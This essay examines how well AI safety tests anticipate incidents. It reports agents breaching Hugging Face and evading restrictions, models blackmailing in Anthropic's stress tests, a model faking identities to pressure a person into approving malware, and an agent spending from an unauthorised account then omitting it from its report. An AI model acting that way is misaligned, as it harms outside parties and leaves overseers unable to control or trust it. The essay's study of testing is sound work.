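Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI for only six days, focused mainly on the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, so the account of events in May relies on OpenAI's own statements. They also dispute the motive given in OpenAI's report, which describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

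Many security specialists think avoiding the incident required much less foresight than this suggests. The experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blame preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, accused the big AI companies of "fear-mongering" about something practitioners had known for years. A company can sometimes prevent a harm without knowing much about how it would happen, and the experts are probably right that better isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had predicted the message board.

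### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic stress-tested 16 models in invented scenarios for what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the organisation it works for. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that some models "resorted to malicious insider behaviours", including blackmail, to complete a task. The blackmail had no real victim, so it wasn't an incident in the sense used here, though Mawson presents the test and the Hugging Face breach as two incidents in which models went rogue.

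One could object that the scenarios were contrived, since a tester who writes the whole situation can make a bad choice far more tempting, or a good one far harder to find, than it would be in an ordinary office. That is a strong reason not to treat the rate of blackmail in the test as a forecast of its rate in use, but it does little to weaken the claim that the models could blackmail someone.

Later events partly resemble the scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities that summer to pressure a real person into approving its attempts to install malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). AISI was testing the model's ability to break into a simulated network at the time. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing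 with real people.

As in the invented scenarios, the model manipulated a person who stood between it and its goal. But it used deception, whereas the 2025 models had used blackmail. Its conduct was also an extension of its task, because AISI had asked it to hack something. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. This too resembles the scenarios, since it is close to what a malicious employee might do.

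We can't tell from either event how often an ordinary office assistant would turn on its employer, but both make it harder to dismiss a scenario just because it sounds like fiction. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that if someone had posted the Hugging Face attack as a story, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". However, people have written many stories about AI, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that didn't come true. A description as loose as "an agent manipulates someone to get its way" will also fit many later events.

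### When the test is the incident

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents during tests in 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, mistakenly gave some of them internet access. The models had instructions to attack a fictional company and broke into a real website with the same name. Meta confirmed that one of its models had altered another company's internal systems after a similar mistake by Irregular.

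Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's breach, in which agents worked their way around restrictions, from the cases at Google, Meta and Anthropic, which those companies traced to test environments left connected to the internet by mistake. A model that attacks the wrong website because its testers misled it has shown skill and perhaps poor judgement, but not the willingness to ignore testers' limits that OpenAI's agents showed. OpenAI later said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected.

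These accidents happened partly because testers were trying to make their tests better. Removing a model's safeguards and testing it in realistic conditions make the results more informative, but they also make a mistake more harmful. One person familiar with the Irregular cases told Axios that the models had internet access for the sake of realism. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius".

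It is therefore hard to say whether tests revealed the danger before any harm. OpenAI learned a great deal about its research model before any customer could use it, but the breach had already harmed Hugging Face. The breach also doesn't show how the models would behave in public use. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

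### What published tests look for

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks each one covered. Their review gives some idea of how often anyone looks for unexpected harms.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined in advance and understood, such as bias measured with set phrases | 170 |
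| Anticipated but not yet well understood | 33 |
| Documented in other research but rarely treated as a safety problem | 5 |
| Unforeseen | 2 |

The first row accounts for 81% of the total. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they cover or leave out, so someone reading a good score often can't tell what wasn't tested. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. A benchmark without this distinction would count reading a hidden answer file and attacking a stranger's server as one failure each.

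The 81% covers only published benchmarks, and companies use other tests too. A benchmark needs fixed questions so that people can compare models, and it is hard to write questions about a risk nobody has thought of. Open-ended testing by experts is better suited to finding such risks, and at OpenAI in April 2025 it was the experts who sensed something wrong.

The shortage of tests for unforeseen risks also doesn't explain the two main failures very well. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but hadn't made it part of the release process. Researchers had already named sandbox escapes, and a public test for them existed. Calculator hacking is a better example of a behaviour nobody had listed. One of the review's two exceptions might have helped with the message board. It is a kind of test that puts many agents together and is used to look for behaviour that appears only when they interact, such as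 herding.

### Why a tally of cases misleads

Counting famous cases like these can make testers seem to miss more than they do, because faults caught before release don't cause incidents. Suppose an industry tests 1,000 updates, of which 50 have a dangerous fault. The tests flag 45 of the faulty updates and 90 harmless ones, and the companies withdraw everything flagged. The other five faulty updates reach the public, and each causes an incident. A journalist who looks into those five incidents will find that the tests missed the fault every time, although they caught 90% of the faults overall.

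The journalist would have found the same thing if only five updates had been faulty and the tests had caught none, so incidents alone can't show how good the tests are.

Harms that tests prevent are hard to count. In September 2026, OpenAI held back the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The decision may have prevented serious harm or delayed a harmless product. Public experience can't show which, because the public hasn't used the model.

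False alarms are just as hard to find, because a company that investigates a warning and finds nothing has little reason to announce it. In the invented industry, 90 of the 135 warnings were false. If those 90 are left out of the record, every recorded warning seems to have come true.

Hindsight also makes the warnings that came true look clearer than they were. The remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off seems significant now, but it would mean much less if somebody had said the same about each of the five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness that OpenAI released in about a year.

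The alarm on 27 June raises the same question. Suppose a company gets 200 alarms like it each year, and one comes before a serious breach. Staff who let every test continue would be right 199 times, but stopping every test would still be the better policy if it would prevent the breach and the breach would do more than 200 times as much harm as a stop. Stopping an evaluation for a day or two does fairly little harm, so the staff could have been wrong to continue even if any sensible person would have thought a breach unlikely at the time.

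The list of known incidents is also incomplete, and some kinds of incident are more likely to be missing than others. The public heard about the break-in at Hugging Face because the company discovered it, but events with no victim to complain may surface late or never. On 26 June, an agent in training paid for its work with test cryptocurrency, which had no real value, from an account it had no permission to use. It left this out of its final report. OpenAI found the event only on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

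California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the claims remain unproven and that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If the figure is roughly right, public reports covered about a third of the cases.

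### What a fair record would contain

To score testers fairly, someone would have to write down their predictions before the outcome, including predictions that nothing will go wrong. Each prediction should name the version of the system, the conditions of use, the harm, its probability and a date. OpenAI did much of this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust "in the coming months" was useful as a warning but would be hard to score because nobody had agreed on a measure or a deadline. It would be easier to check a forecast that gave a 30% chance that, before October, agents will evade their developer's controls for at least 24 hours.

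The record would also need to include every alarm, even those not followed by harm, with a note made at the time of what staff knew and decided. People who hadn't made the predictions should then look for harms and near misses, searching just as hard where there was no alarm as where there was one. If they search only after alarms, they will find more problems there whether or not the alarms predict harm.

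Products withdrawn after a warning need a separate category, because counting them as successes would overstate the testers' accuracy and counting them as false alarms would penalize testers whose warnings were heeded. To check a warning about a mild fault, a company could give the flagged version to a small group of willing users. If the fault is dangerous, it could run the withheld model on copies of real tasks in a properly isolated environment, although this would have the same weaknesses as other tests.

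In the invented industry, such a record would show that the tests caught 45 of 50 faulty updates and wrongly flagged 90 of 950 harmless ones. Of the 865 updates that passed, 5 were faulty, or about 0.6%, compared with 5% of all updates before testing. A company about to release an update that has passed its tests needs the 0.6% figure most, and can't work it out from the five incidents in the newspapers.
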